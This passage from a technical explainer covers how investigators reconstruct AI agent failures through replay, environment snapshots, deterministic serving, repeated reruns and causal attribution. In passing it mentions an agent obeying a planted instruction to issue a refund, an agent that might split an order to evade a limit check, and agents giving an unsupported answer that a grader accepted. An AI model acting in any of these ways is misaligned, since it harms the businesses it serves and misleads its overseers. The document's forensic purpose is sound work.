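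The 141 that escaped sound worse than they are. No test based on these recordings could have caught 110 of them, because the change made no difference for the recorded input. If the limit were $10,000, for example, replacing "more than" with "at least" would not alter the decision on an order for $190,000. The other 31 changed details that the test deliberately ignores, such as a status label, and still blocked the action. That leaves

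$$\frac{51}{192 - 110} = \frac{51}{82} \approx 62\%$$

of the mutants that changed any behaviour on the recorded input, and none of those that escaped let the unsafe action through. The same people wrote the incidents, the checks and the tests, so these figures show that the method works on suitable cases, not how often it would catch faults elsewhere.

A passed test shows only that the check stops this particular order. It doesn't explain why the agent confused dollars with shares. If the test used a simulated model, it also can't show what a real agent would do after a refusal. A real agent might split the order into smaller ones that each stay under the limit.

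### Where replay breaks

Replays often fail because the recorder missed something. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, on ten scenarios in which agents decided whether to release a piece of software. During replay, none made a live model call, as intended, but only two finished within five minutes. The replay used recorded answers for the model but not for the tools, so the other eight tried to reach real machines over the network and hung. Those machines were unreachable, so a longer time limit would not have helped. Yet NovaFabric's report on each replay listed the tool calls as answered from the recording.

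The same evaluation found a more worrying fault in the recording. An earlier version had saved no network calls, file events or human approvals in any real run, and had reported no error. The part of the program that stored these events was not connected in the process that ran the agent. After the developers connected it, network events were still missing when a model streamed its answer (sent it piece by piece). The recorder tried to measure the answer before it had arrived, got an error and, by design, discarded the event so that the error would not interrupt the agent. This design is sensible for a live product, but the recorder should at least log its own failures, or investigators may take a gap as proof that nothing happened.

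Seyedkazemi Ardebili's second *NovaFabric* report (2026) describes later repairs. Replay now stops with an error at any divergence, and it can serve recorded results for MCP tools and for other tools the developer has declared. Nobody has yet rerun the ten scenarios with these changes.

Even a working recorder can miss information about a streamed answer. Chronicle stores only the assembled answer, which is enough if the harness waits for all of it. If the harness starts a tool before the answer is complete, or the user presses stop, the investigator also needs to know which pieces had arrived by then.

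Parallel tool calls can finish in a different order on replay, a problem that rr solves for threads by running one at a time. Suppose an agent asks two shops for a price at once and the harness appends the answers in the order they arrive. If that order changes in a replay, the next request to the model has different text. Chronicle doesn't capture concurrent tool calls. Luan and colleagues record the order of events and compare the replay against it, but they leave the scheduling to the agent's own software, so a replay can stop just because two answers arrived in a different order. Making the harness wait for each answer in turn would prevent this but make agents slower.

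Once any model call is live, the agent may request something that the record does not contain. In the medicine case, a live rerun might search for "weekly dose" where the original searched for the name of the medicine. Khatchadourian warns that a canned list of responses is not enough and that the experimenter needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls. Every available rule has a drawback. Stopping the run leaves the investigator with only the runs that resemble the original. An error message gives the model information it did not have in June. A live search may return the pharmacy's corrected page from August, or fail for an unrelated reason. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's server, which had answered normally in the original run, refused during the live part because of too many requests.

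Actions that change something outside the harness can also cause problems in a replay. If the original agent created a file, the replay may return the recorded message "file created" without creating the file, and the harness continues as though it existed. A full replay can still finish, because later attempts to read the file also get recorded answers. In a partial replay, a live tool may look for the file and not find it. Luan and colleagues therefore require that the live part not depend on such a change, unless the investigator can safely repeat the action in a reset environment or restore the environment from a saved copy.

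## Snapshots of an agent's environment

A snapshot is a saved copy of an agent's environment. A partial replay that starts from a snapshot has the files the agent had created by then, so live tools can find them. Most snapshot tools are designed to let agents undo mistakes or try several approaches from the same starting point. Investigators can use them too, although some of the default settings are poorly suited to investigations.

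### Files

Agents often run their commands in a container, a group of programs that has its own files but shares an operating system with the rest of the machine. A container starts from an image, a stack of read-only layers of files, and adds a writable layer on top. When a program first changes a file from the image, the system copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy, a method called copy-on-write. To take a snapshot, the system can make the writable layer read-only and add an empty writable layer above it. This doesn't require copying any files, and later snapshots share the old layers.

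This saves a lot of space because agents change little at a time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that the coding agents it tested changed about 0.005% of their file data in an average step. File snapshots are also fast. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots, took at most 22 ms per snapshot, even under heavy load.

Many tools save only some of the files in an agent's environment. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the defaults of several agent systems. Cline, a coding agent, saves everything in the project folder. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, does much the same but skips files larger than 10 MB. Neither saves software that the agent installed elsewhere on the machine. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, saves the home folder by default, plus the messages and event log, but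 never anything in a folder named `.cache`, according to the institute's *Agent Checkpointing*.

File snapshots also leave out everything in memory, such as an open terminal session or the variables of a running script. The container software Docker can save a container's files as a new image, but *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that stopping the container and relaunching it from that image discards whatever the container had in memory.

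### Running programs and whole machines

A Linux tool called CRIU can save running programs by freezing them and storing their memory, open files and relations to one another (*TClone*, 2026). *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) used it to save a web browser in the middle of a task, including data that a page's scripts held in memory, which a screenshot would not show. The browser's network connections close when CRIU restores it, so the browser has to reconnect.

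Programs take longer to save than files because they usually have much more changed data. Wu, Chang and colleagues saved 16 sets of programs at once, each set with 128 MB of memory, in 1.3 seconds. Saving 64 sets of 1 GB each took 47 seconds.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a snapshot of one can include all of its memory and its disk. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, saves memory but needs a separate copy of the disk. E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker, saves both and pauses the machine while saving them.

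The table gives average times from Dong and colleagues, who ran five methods on the same coding tasks. The Docker row is a rough range from their overview.

| Method | What it saves | What it misses | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker image and restart | The container's files | Memory | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Copy of the project folder, then rerunning past commands | Project files | Memory, unless the rerun rebuilds it | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
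| CRIU and a copy of the files | Files and chosen programs | Other programs on the machine | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | Disk and memory | Everything outside the machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B (virtual machine) | Disk and memory | Everything outside the machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Changes to the task's files and programs | Files elsewhere, the operating system's own state | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

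DeltaBox is the researchers' own system, and is fast because it stores only what has changed since the last snapshot. Fast restoring matters for an agent that goes back dozens of times during a task. An investigator who restores one snapshot can easily wait 14 seconds, or longer for a large program. *Readie* (2026) timed 50 restores and found that each took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte of memory, which is 3.4 seconds for 1,000 MB. Save time matters more than restore time because saving adds time to every run, including the great majority that never cause an incident.

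Storage can also add up. Wu, Chang and colleagues cite a typical memory footprint of 185 MB for an agent's software, and expect 117 turns per task on their command-line tests. A full copy of the memory after every turn would take up

$$117 \times 185\text{ MB} \approx 21.6\text{ GB}$$

for one task. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, an average step changed 12.2% of memory. If the same held here, storing only the changes would need about 2.6 GB.

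An agent that continues from an incomplete snapshot can fail a task it had already solved. Wu, Chang and colleagues took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had solved, interrupted each run at a random point, and continued it from a partial copy. When they replayed the recorded actions, 6% of the tasks succeeded from the chat history alone and 48% from the chat history and the files. When a live model continued the runs instead, the figures were 28% and 34%. In later tests, a system that also saved running programs when they had changed recovered every task.

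The live model did better with the chat history alone because it sometimes noticed that things were missing and repaired them. These repairs are useful after a crash, but they would mislead an investigator because the agent would be reacting to damage that wasn't in the original run.

### Databases

Many databases log every change, so an administrator can restore a backup and apply the log up to a chosen second. The same method can reconstruct an assistant's memory notes. The restored database should be a separate copy, since rewinding the live one would erase all later changes. Restoring takes longer when the backup is larger or the log is longer. Some newer databases, such as Neon and Dolt, can instead create a branch, an independent version that starts from an earlier state.

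An agent's operator often has no access to the backups or the log because the database belongs to another company. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a proxy between the agent and the database. The proxy saves the old values of any rows the agent is about to change, makes the change, and records which rows were affected. These steps form one transaction, so either all three succeed or none do. To restore an earlier state, the proxy undoes the changes in reverse order. It rejects any request it can't undo. On administration tasks, including some with a remote database, the whole system added 1–3% to the completion time.

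The saved values would also be good evidence, since they show each row as it was just before the agent changed it. But they don't show rows that the agent only read, and a failure may depend on those.

### A file and a row that never existed together

Accurate copies can contradict one another if they were made at different times. In a hypothetical case, an agent refunds an order in a shop's database, then notes the refund in a report file. Separate programs back up the database and the files.

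| Time | Event | Report file | Row for order 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | The first program copies the database | Empty | "paid" |
| 10:00:03 | The agent refunds the order | Empty | "refunded" |
| 10:00:05 | The agent adds a line to its report | "118 refunded" | "refunded" |
| 10:00:06 | The second program copies the files | "118 refunded" | "refunded" |

An investigator who combines the two copies sees a report containing "118 refunded" and a row marked "paid", a state the environment was never in. The agent appears to have claimed a refund it never made. If the programs had run in the opposite order, the report would be empty and the row would be marked "refunded", and the agent would appear to have hidden the refund.

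To prevent this, the harness can take both copies while nothing is changing. The system built by Guo and colleagues waits for tool calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the agent's programs. It then copies the memory and the files, records how many remote calls the agent has made, and lets everything continue. The snapshot counts as valid only if every part succeeded. The system can't freeze a remote service, so Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. That assumption wouldn't hold in a busy shop, where customers and staff constantly change the same tables.

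Memory and files can become inconsistent in the same way. After a restore replaces a file, a running program may keep working from the old version it holds in memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this with AppWorld, the test environment with simulated apps. They restored its database files, but the running program kept using the database it already had open in memory and raised no error. They noticed only because they compared a hash of the restored state with the original.

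### The position in a random sequence

Even a snapshot with a matching hash can behave differently from the original if it omits the state of the random number generator. Programs usually compute "random" numbers with a fixed rule $G$:

$$r_{n+1} = G(r_n)$$

A random number generator computes its first value $r_0$ from the seed and each later value from the one before. Suppose the original run has used 40 numbers by the time of the snapshot. It will use the 41st next, but if the snapshot saves only the seed, the restored program will start again at the first.

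Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured the effect in a test environment whose tools failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times, and continued each copy with a fixed program instead of a model. The five copies of a state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. When the snapshot also included the random number generator's position, every copy matched the original.

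Restoring a snapshot twice and comparing the results is therefore a poor test, because both copies can be wrong in the same way. The restored state has to be compared with the original run, or with a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning, which also matched in all 24 cases. Comparing only final outcomes would have missed the problem, since the program retried any tool that failed and the final grade was the same in every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether the differences would change what a live model does.

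### 71 failed runs in AppWorld

The failed AppWorld runs that Liu and Lu replayed show the same problem on real failures. They were all 71 failures among 147 archived runs of an agent that used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Liu and Lu replayed each of them twice with the declared settings and twice with the generator reset before every interaction, which makes 284 attempts. A run counted as a match only if both of its replays agreed with the archive. The results depended heavily on what they compared:

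| What had to match the archive | Declared settings | Generator reset before every interaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 | 26 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 | 0 |

One run is missing from the last two rows because its replays never finished within the time limit. Most of the gap of 26 came from changed expiry times in login credentials, which the second row excludes.

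Databases can record the same changes in a different order, so Liu and Lu checked the remaining gap of four by comparing the actual rows. In all four cases, the two kinds of replay had left different data in the simulated phone app, including different password-reset codes.

They then took a run for which both kinds of replay had passed every check. It had 65 interactions and 1,365 requests to the simulated apps, and both replays ended with identical database rows. Liu and Lu added one more call, which asked for a password-reset code for a fixed email address. Both replays received the same success reply but wrote different rows to the database, because the app had drawn the reset code from the random number generator, whose position differed between the replays. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same position before the call, the rows matched.

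Both codes were valid, so the difference did no harm. But an investigator who had checked every output and every row would have found no sign that the next call would turn out differently.

A second test on the same run showed a larger effect. The agent had logged in 20 times, and each login produced a credential with a randomly chosen expiry time. Resetting the generator made the credentials identical, while the declared settings gave 20 different ones. Liu and Lu had each replay log out of the current session, then use the first credential to add to a playlist. The app allowed this with the declared settings, because logging out had cancelled a different credential, but refused it with the resets. The logs of the original run also contain only one credential, so the replay with resets matched it more closely on this point. The replay with the declared settings had also passed every check,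 yet it allowed an action that the app would probably have refused in the original run.

The study also shows why an investigator should copy the environment's state before running any diagnostic tool on it. AppWorld's checker, which decides whether a run succeeded, changed which database the export function read from. If Liu and Lu had exported the data after running the checker, ten of the 68 matches would have looked like mismatches, though the original rows were intact.

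All these results come from one old version of AppWorld and one harness. The replays ran recorded code without a live model. Liu and Lu picked the last two tests because they were informative, so those two tests don't show how common such differences are. A smaller check of 12 runs in another test environment found no such differences.

### What a snapshot cannot hold

After a restore, the agent's surroundings are a mixture of old and new. In a simplified version of the notation used by Wu, Li and colleagues, the result is

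$$\hat{X} = (C_K, R, W_{\text{now}})$$

where $C_K$ is the saved state of the components $K$ that the snapshot covers, $R$ is whatever state the agent's other components are in, and $W_{\text{now}}$ is the outside world at the time of the restore. Better software can bring more components into $K$, but the outside world stays in the present.

Remote services are the largest part of $W_{\text{now}}$. In the medicine case, a perfect June snapshot of the assistant's machine, restored in September, would still load the pharmacy's corrected page unless the harness had captured the June version. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, checks recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes before it lets a restored agent continue. If a later replay diverges, for example because a command uses the network, *SecondChance* treats any result that depends on the difference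 as unverified.

Login credentials saved in a snapshot may no longer work. A credential that expired in July will fail in September, and the agent will get a login error that didn't occur in the original run. Setting the sandbox's clock back doesn't help, because the remote server uses its own clock. The investigator can ask for a new credential, but if the old one appeared in the agent's context, replacing it changes the text the model receives.

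A restored program's clock may also jump forward three months between two instructions. The program might then run every scheduled job it has missed, or discard its stored data as out of date. If the clock is set to June instead, other machines may refuse to connect.

Finally, restoring a snapshot doesn't undo what the agent has already done to other people's systems, such as sending a payment or an email. The agent may also repeat these actions. If it is restored to the moment before a payment, for example, it may pay a second time. Investigators should cut off the restored agent's network access or connect it to imitations of the services it used.

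### When to take a snapshot

Suppose an agent deletes a client's folder in turn 60 of a task, and a monitor raises an alarm in turn 75. The timing of the harness's snapshots determines what the investigator can recover.

| When the harness takes snapshots | Latest snapshot from before the deletion |
|---|---|
| After every turn | Turn 59 |
| After every turn that changed something | The last such turn, with nothing changed since |
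| Before commands on a list of risky ones | Turn 59 if the list includes this command, otherwise an earlier turn or none |
| Every 500,000 tokens | Possibly dozens of turns earlier, or none |
| After an alarm | None |

Taking a full snapshot after every turn gives the best record, but it can be very slow when many agents share a machine. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that it made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on one host. Most of these snapshots were unnecessary, since over 75% of turns changed nothing that a restored agent would need.

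If the user turns snapshots on, Hermes takes one before it writes to a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. Destructive commands can be hard to recognise. In the runs that Wu, Chang and colleagues examined, 60% of tool calls were shell commands, and a command that starts a script doesn't show what the script will do. Their system tracks which files and programs change during a turn, and takes a snapshot only if something relevant changed. Up to 87% of turns needed no snapshot, and tasks took at most 1.9% longer than without snapshots. This approach seems the best choice for most deployers, because nobody has to predict which command will do harm.

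Snapshots taken between turns miss what happens within a turn. If a script creates a file, sends it somewhere and deletes it before the turn ends, no snapshot contains the file. Less frequent snapshots miss more. With Inspect's default interval of 500,000 tokens, an investigator might have to restore a much earlier state and repeat the recorded commands, some of which may no longer work.

A snapshot taken after an alarm takes very few resources and can preserve programs that are still running, which helps if an attack is in progress. It can't recover the state before the harm, and it may be taken too late to capture even the state just after it. In July 2026, for example, container resets erased some records of the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

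Snapshots may also be deleted before anyone looks at them. Hermes keeps at most 20 for each project by default. In the documentation for its evaluation tool Hawk, the AI-testing nonprofit METR tells users to delete old snapshots themselves because storage grows with every run. Inspect deletes its snapshots once an evaluation completes successfully, unless the user changes the setting. This default makes sense for recovering from crashes, but an agent can do harm while completing its task, and no snapshot would then be left to restore.

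## Rerunning the model to find the cause

An investigator who has the original context, and a restored environment if the agent used tools, can rerun the model. Two runs from the same context can differ, so a single rerun is weak evidence about the cause. Investigators need to rerun the model many times with and without the suspected cause and compare how often the failure happens.

### Why the same context can give a different output

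The best-known reason is sampling. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The server then draws a token at random. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of drawing the token with the highest score approaches 1.

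Hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

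The same request can produce different outputs because the server processes requests in groups, called batches, whose size varies. A busy server has larger batches than a quiet one, and the software divides up the sums differently for each size. Users can't see how many other people are sending requests, so to them the output changes for no apparent reason. A common theory was that the output changes because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), every result was identical to the last bit.

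The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. The model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

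Sometimes the final answer changes too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school maths problems and changed only the server load, which altered 33 answers (2.5%). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs also affect the output. The effect is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can make the whole chain of thought diverge.

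### Deterministic serving in 2026

The remedy is to do the additions in a fixed order that doesn't depend on the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with this change, compared with 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. vLLM, a similar program, now has one too.

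These modes are slow. On two larger models, Xin and colleagues measured 1.59 to 6.34 times the usual time per token for SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times for vLLM's. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why people mostly used deterministic serving for debugging and verification in early 2026. Newer research systems are faster. *Detent* takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time when its developers tune it for the load, and *CoRun* (2026) reports 15–324% more output per second than earlier deterministic methods.

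The modes also don't work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw scores bit by bit under different conditions. The scores always matched in vLLM's mode with Llama 3.1 8B, but both programs' modes produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B.

One of these tests is particularly relevant to reruns. A model generates its output one token at a time, but when an investigator restarts from a recorded point, the server may process all the earlier text at once. For Gemma, the scores from these two methods matched in only 3 to 192 of 384 comparisons, depending on the program and its settings. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch doesn't necessarily indicate a bug or change the chosen token. With their system, the scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the ordinary modes.

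Deterministic serving would help investigators most if the deployer was already using it when the failure happened and had logged the seed and settings. Turning it on afterwards doesn't recover the original answer, because nobody knows which other requests were in the batch. At temperature 0, a deterministic server also returns the same answer every time, so an investigator who runs it 1,000 times might mistake one piece of evidence for 1,000.

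### A different model under the same name

The provider may also have changed something between the incident and the rerun. Luan and colleagues ran their repair experiments over two days in June 2026 on a hosted model they requested as `deepseek-v4-flash`. They caution that this name is only what they requested and doesn't identify a verified, unchanging version. Their records don't confirm which company ran the model or which revision it used. An investigator who reruns a model months after an incident, with only its name from the log, can't confirm these details either.

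Logged settings can also be wrong. In some of Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of 0, but the software never sent a temperature to Anthropic, so Anthropic's default applied. Rerunning those experiments at temperature 0 would test a different configuration. Shah notes that some current models don't accept a temperature setting at all.

Once a developer retires a model version, outsiders can rerun it only if they have its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They can test whether the recorded context also misleads a newer model, but this does not show how often the old one would have failed.

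### How many reruns a rare failure needs

Suppose that a failure happens with probability $p$ in each run from the same context. If the runs are independent, the probability that $n$ reruns all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, an investigator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure rate per run | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 20 reruns all miss it |
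|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Under 0.001% |
| 10% | 29 | 12% |
| 1% | 299 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 98% |

Twenty reruns would usually miss a failure that happens 1% of the time. If 10,000 people a day used the assistant this way, that failure would harm about 100 of them.

The calculation also works in reverse. After $n$ reruns without a failure, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

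$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good when $n$ is large. After 20 clean reruns, the exact limit is 14%, and after 299 it is 1%.

"Could not reproduce" therefore means that the failure is probably rarer than a limit calculated from the number of reruns. It doesn't show that the failure never happened or that the user made it up. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so even 10,000 clean reruns with the September note and page provide no evidence about the June answer.

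Reruns may not be independent, either. If "New York City" came up in 0.8% of independent runs, 100 reruns would have a 45% chance of never producing it. But it may have appeared only with certain batch sizes, in which case a test server with little traffic might never produce it, however many times the model is rerun.

Identical results in a few reruns are weak evidence of stability. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that picks one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that all runs agree is $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 73\%$ for three runs and 43% for eight. A company that runs the system three times is therefore more likely to find it consistent than one that runs it eight times.

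A rerun may fail for a different reason than the original run did. Luan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each new failure had the same cause as the original. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure in about 68% of cases. When they replayed recorded answers up to the step where the failure began and ran live from there, the rate rose to 80.78%. The improvement was about 10 percentage points when the recording covered only two or three steps, and nearly 26 when it covered at least nine. But in one case, three reruns from the same recorded point produced three different unsupported answers.

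### Repairs that are only fresh draws

After an incident, a company often changes something, runs the task again and reports that the problem is gone. Luan and colleagues asked whether such repairs achieve anything that rerunning the task unchanged would not. They used 536 failed runs on web tasks from three multi-agent systems.

Each method got up to three attempts per failure. Starting over without any changes "repaired" 6.90% of the failures. Showing the agents their failed answer and asking them to look for mistakes repaired 4.29%, and adding a critic agent that gave advice repaired 3.73%. The differences were not statistically significant, so there was no evidence that either kind of feedback worked better than starting over.

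Successful runs were just as unstable. When 54 of them were repeated three times each with nothing changed, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. The agents succeeded at these tasks only about one time in nine, so many of the original successes were probably lucky.

A rerun can also pass without fixing what went wrong. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They couldn't get the weather data in the original run or any of the reruns. After the plain restart, they answered 30%, based on general historical patterns, and the automatic grader accepted it.

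A targeted repair did better. The researchers used rules and a language model to look for symptoms, such as an agent repeating an action that couldn't succeed. They then replayed the run up to the suspicious step, added an instruction about that symptom and let the run continue live. This repaired 20.15% of the failures in a single attempt, compared with 3.73% when they intervened at a random step without such an instruction. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much from the instruction, and the experiments used only one model.

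A company that claims a repair should therefore rerun the unchanged system equally often and report both success rates.

### Causal Agent Replay

Comparing rates in this way can also help to locate the cause within a run. Shah's Causal Agent Replay makes many reruns from a recorded step after one of five kinds of change, which the medicine case can illustrate:

| Change | In the medicine case |
|---|---|
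| Redraw the action from the same context | Let the model answer again |
| Replace the action | Have the assistant ask how often she takes the medicine |
| Replace the observation | Return a page about the right illness |
| Edit the context | Add "once a week" to the note |
| Swap the model from this step onwards | Let another model answer |

The share of reruns with a bad outcome estimates the probability of failure after the change. Each estimate comes with a confidence interval, which can be wide. For example, three bad outcomes in 20 reruns are compatible with a true rate between 5% and 36%.

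Redrawing a step changes only the random draw, so it tests whether the run could still have turned out differently at that point. But redrawing one step also redraws every later step, which makes harmless early steps look like causes. Suppose the customer-support agent with the planted instruction decides on the refund in 40% of draws. Redrawing its earlier order lookup lowers the refund rate from 100% to 40%, but only because the agent then makes its decision again. Redrawing the decision itself also gives 40%. Redrawing the refund call leaves the rate at 100% because the decision is already in the context.

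Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome, which here is the decision. With too few reruns, this rule can miss the decisive step, because the confidence interval for that step's effect may include zero. The rule also fails if the model makes the same bad choice every time. If the planted instruction led to a refund in 100% of draws, redrawing would have no effect at any step, and the investigator would have to change the message instead.

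### When two steps fail together

Sometimes a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability $q = 0.3$ when the agent redraws it, and that both went wrong in the recorded run. Let $v(S)$ be the failure rate when the investigator keeps the recorded actions in the set $S$ and redraws the others:

$$v(\{1,2\}) = 1, \qquad v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = q = 0.3, \qquad v(\varnothing) = q^2 = 0.09$$

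Together, the two recorded mistakes raise the failure rate by $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$. Testing the steps separately doesn't divide this increase correctly between them. Redrawing step 2 lowers the failure rate by 0.70. Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so it lowers the rate by the full 0.91. These two effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the total increase. The latest-step rule would select only step 2, although step 1 was equally necessary.

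The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles this better. It averages what a step adds over every order in which the investigator could fix the recorded actions. With two steps there are two orders. Fixing step 1 first raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.3, and fixing it second raises the rate from 0.3 to 1:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

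Step 2 gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.91. In Shah's test of this case, the program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

This test used a small simulated system whose causes Shah had built in. The latest-step rule also passed a similar test, in which the middle of three steps decided the outcome. Such tests are a sensible start because the right answer is known, but they only show that the calculations work. The demonstrations with agents used simulated tools, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Applying the method to a real incident would also depend on how accurately the investigator had restored the context and environment.

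### Judging from the transcript instead

A less expensive alternative to rerunning the model is to give the transcript to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. A standard test of this is Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which annotators marked the earliest decisive mistake. Shah puts the best accuracy at picking the right step at only about 14% in 2025.

Models have since improved a lot. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52% of the automatically generated runs, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the hand-crafted runs, which average 29 steps, finding it in 39%. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. If those were the sizes, the true accuracy behind the 39% could plausibly be anywhere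 from 24% to 58%.

In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program specifically for this task. On larger parts of the same collection, it scored 45% on short runs and 33% on long ones, compared with 16% and 6% for random guessing. Even the best judges therefore beat chance by a wide margin, but they are still wrong about half the time on short runs and more often on long ones.

Higher scores on newer tests warrant some caution. Jin and colleagues report 91% on Who&When Pro, a later collection with planted mistakes. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined two groups of agents from that collection that recorded their reasoning. In one group, the reasoning nearly always stopped after the planted mistake, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time without reading any of the text. Judges trained on these runs scored at least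 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the mistake, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, though none had scored above 63%.

People disagree about the cause as well. For the 536 failures collected by Luan and colleagues, three annotators chose the same step in 74% of cases. A fourth person then reviewed everything, and in 100 cases the final description of the failure matched none of the original three. Even a careful label is still an opinion if it is based on reading. Transcript judges seem most useful for shortlisting steps that the investigator can then test by rerunning them.

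### Testing the conversation, the note and the page

The same method can test the inputs to a single answer. To include the conversation history, suppose that the user in the medicine case had chatted about setting up a daily pill box just before she asked about her dose. The investigator now has three suspects: the earlier chat, the March note and the June page. There are eight ways to keep or remove them. Suppose that the investigator runs the June version of the model 200 times for each and gets these invented results:

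| Earlier chat | March note | June page | Answers that say to take 5 mg daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | Removed | 2% |
| Kept | Removed | Removed | 2% |
| Removed | Kept | Removed | 4% |
| Removed | Removed | Kept | 10% |
| Kept | Kept | Removed | 6% |
| Kept | Removed | Kept | 14% |
| Removed | Kept | Kept | 70% |
| Kept | Kept | Kept | 90% |

The note and the page each have little effect alone, but together they produce the harmful answer 70% of the time. Adding the chat raises this to 90%. Removing one input at a time from the full context lowers the rate by 20 points for the chat, 76 for the note and 84 for the page. These drops add up to 180 points, although all three inputs together account for only 88. The Shapley shares are 7.7 points for the chat, 36.7 for the note and 43.7 for the page, which add up to 88 apart from rounding.

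In other cases, the note and the page may each be enough to produce the answer alone. Removing just one would then leave the rate near 90%. An investigator who tested them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause, so it's important to remove them together as well.

Whatever replaces a removed input can also affect the model's behavior. If the investigator deletes the page and returns an error message, the error may make the model more careful. Deleting a note shortens the context and moves the rest of the text, so replacing it with an unrelated note of the same length would be a good control. Correcting an input is a narrower test than removing it. Removing the note takes away the dose information, whereas adding "once a week" tests whether the absence of those three words caused the failure.

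The number doubles with every input, so ten memory notes have 1,024 possible combinations. The investigator could begin by removing the notes in groups, then split up any group that changes the result. Small effects also take many runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 22% to 29%, about the average effect of a user profile in the sycophancy experiments, the investigator would need around 600 reruns of each version.

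Even precise rates leave some doubt about an individual answer. With the chat and the page in place, the harmful answer came up in 90% of runs with the note and 14% without it. If the note never prevented a harmful answer, then

$$\frac{90 - 14}{90} \approx 84\%$$

of the harmful answers would not have happened without it. The note was therefore probably necessary for the answer she received in June. More reruns would make the 84% more precise, but they can't show whether her answer was one of the other 16%.

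## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a reconstruction and its gaps

The medicine case involves one user, one note and one web page. In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct a failure involving more than a thousand agents, and they couldn't rerun the model behind most of them.

### What happened

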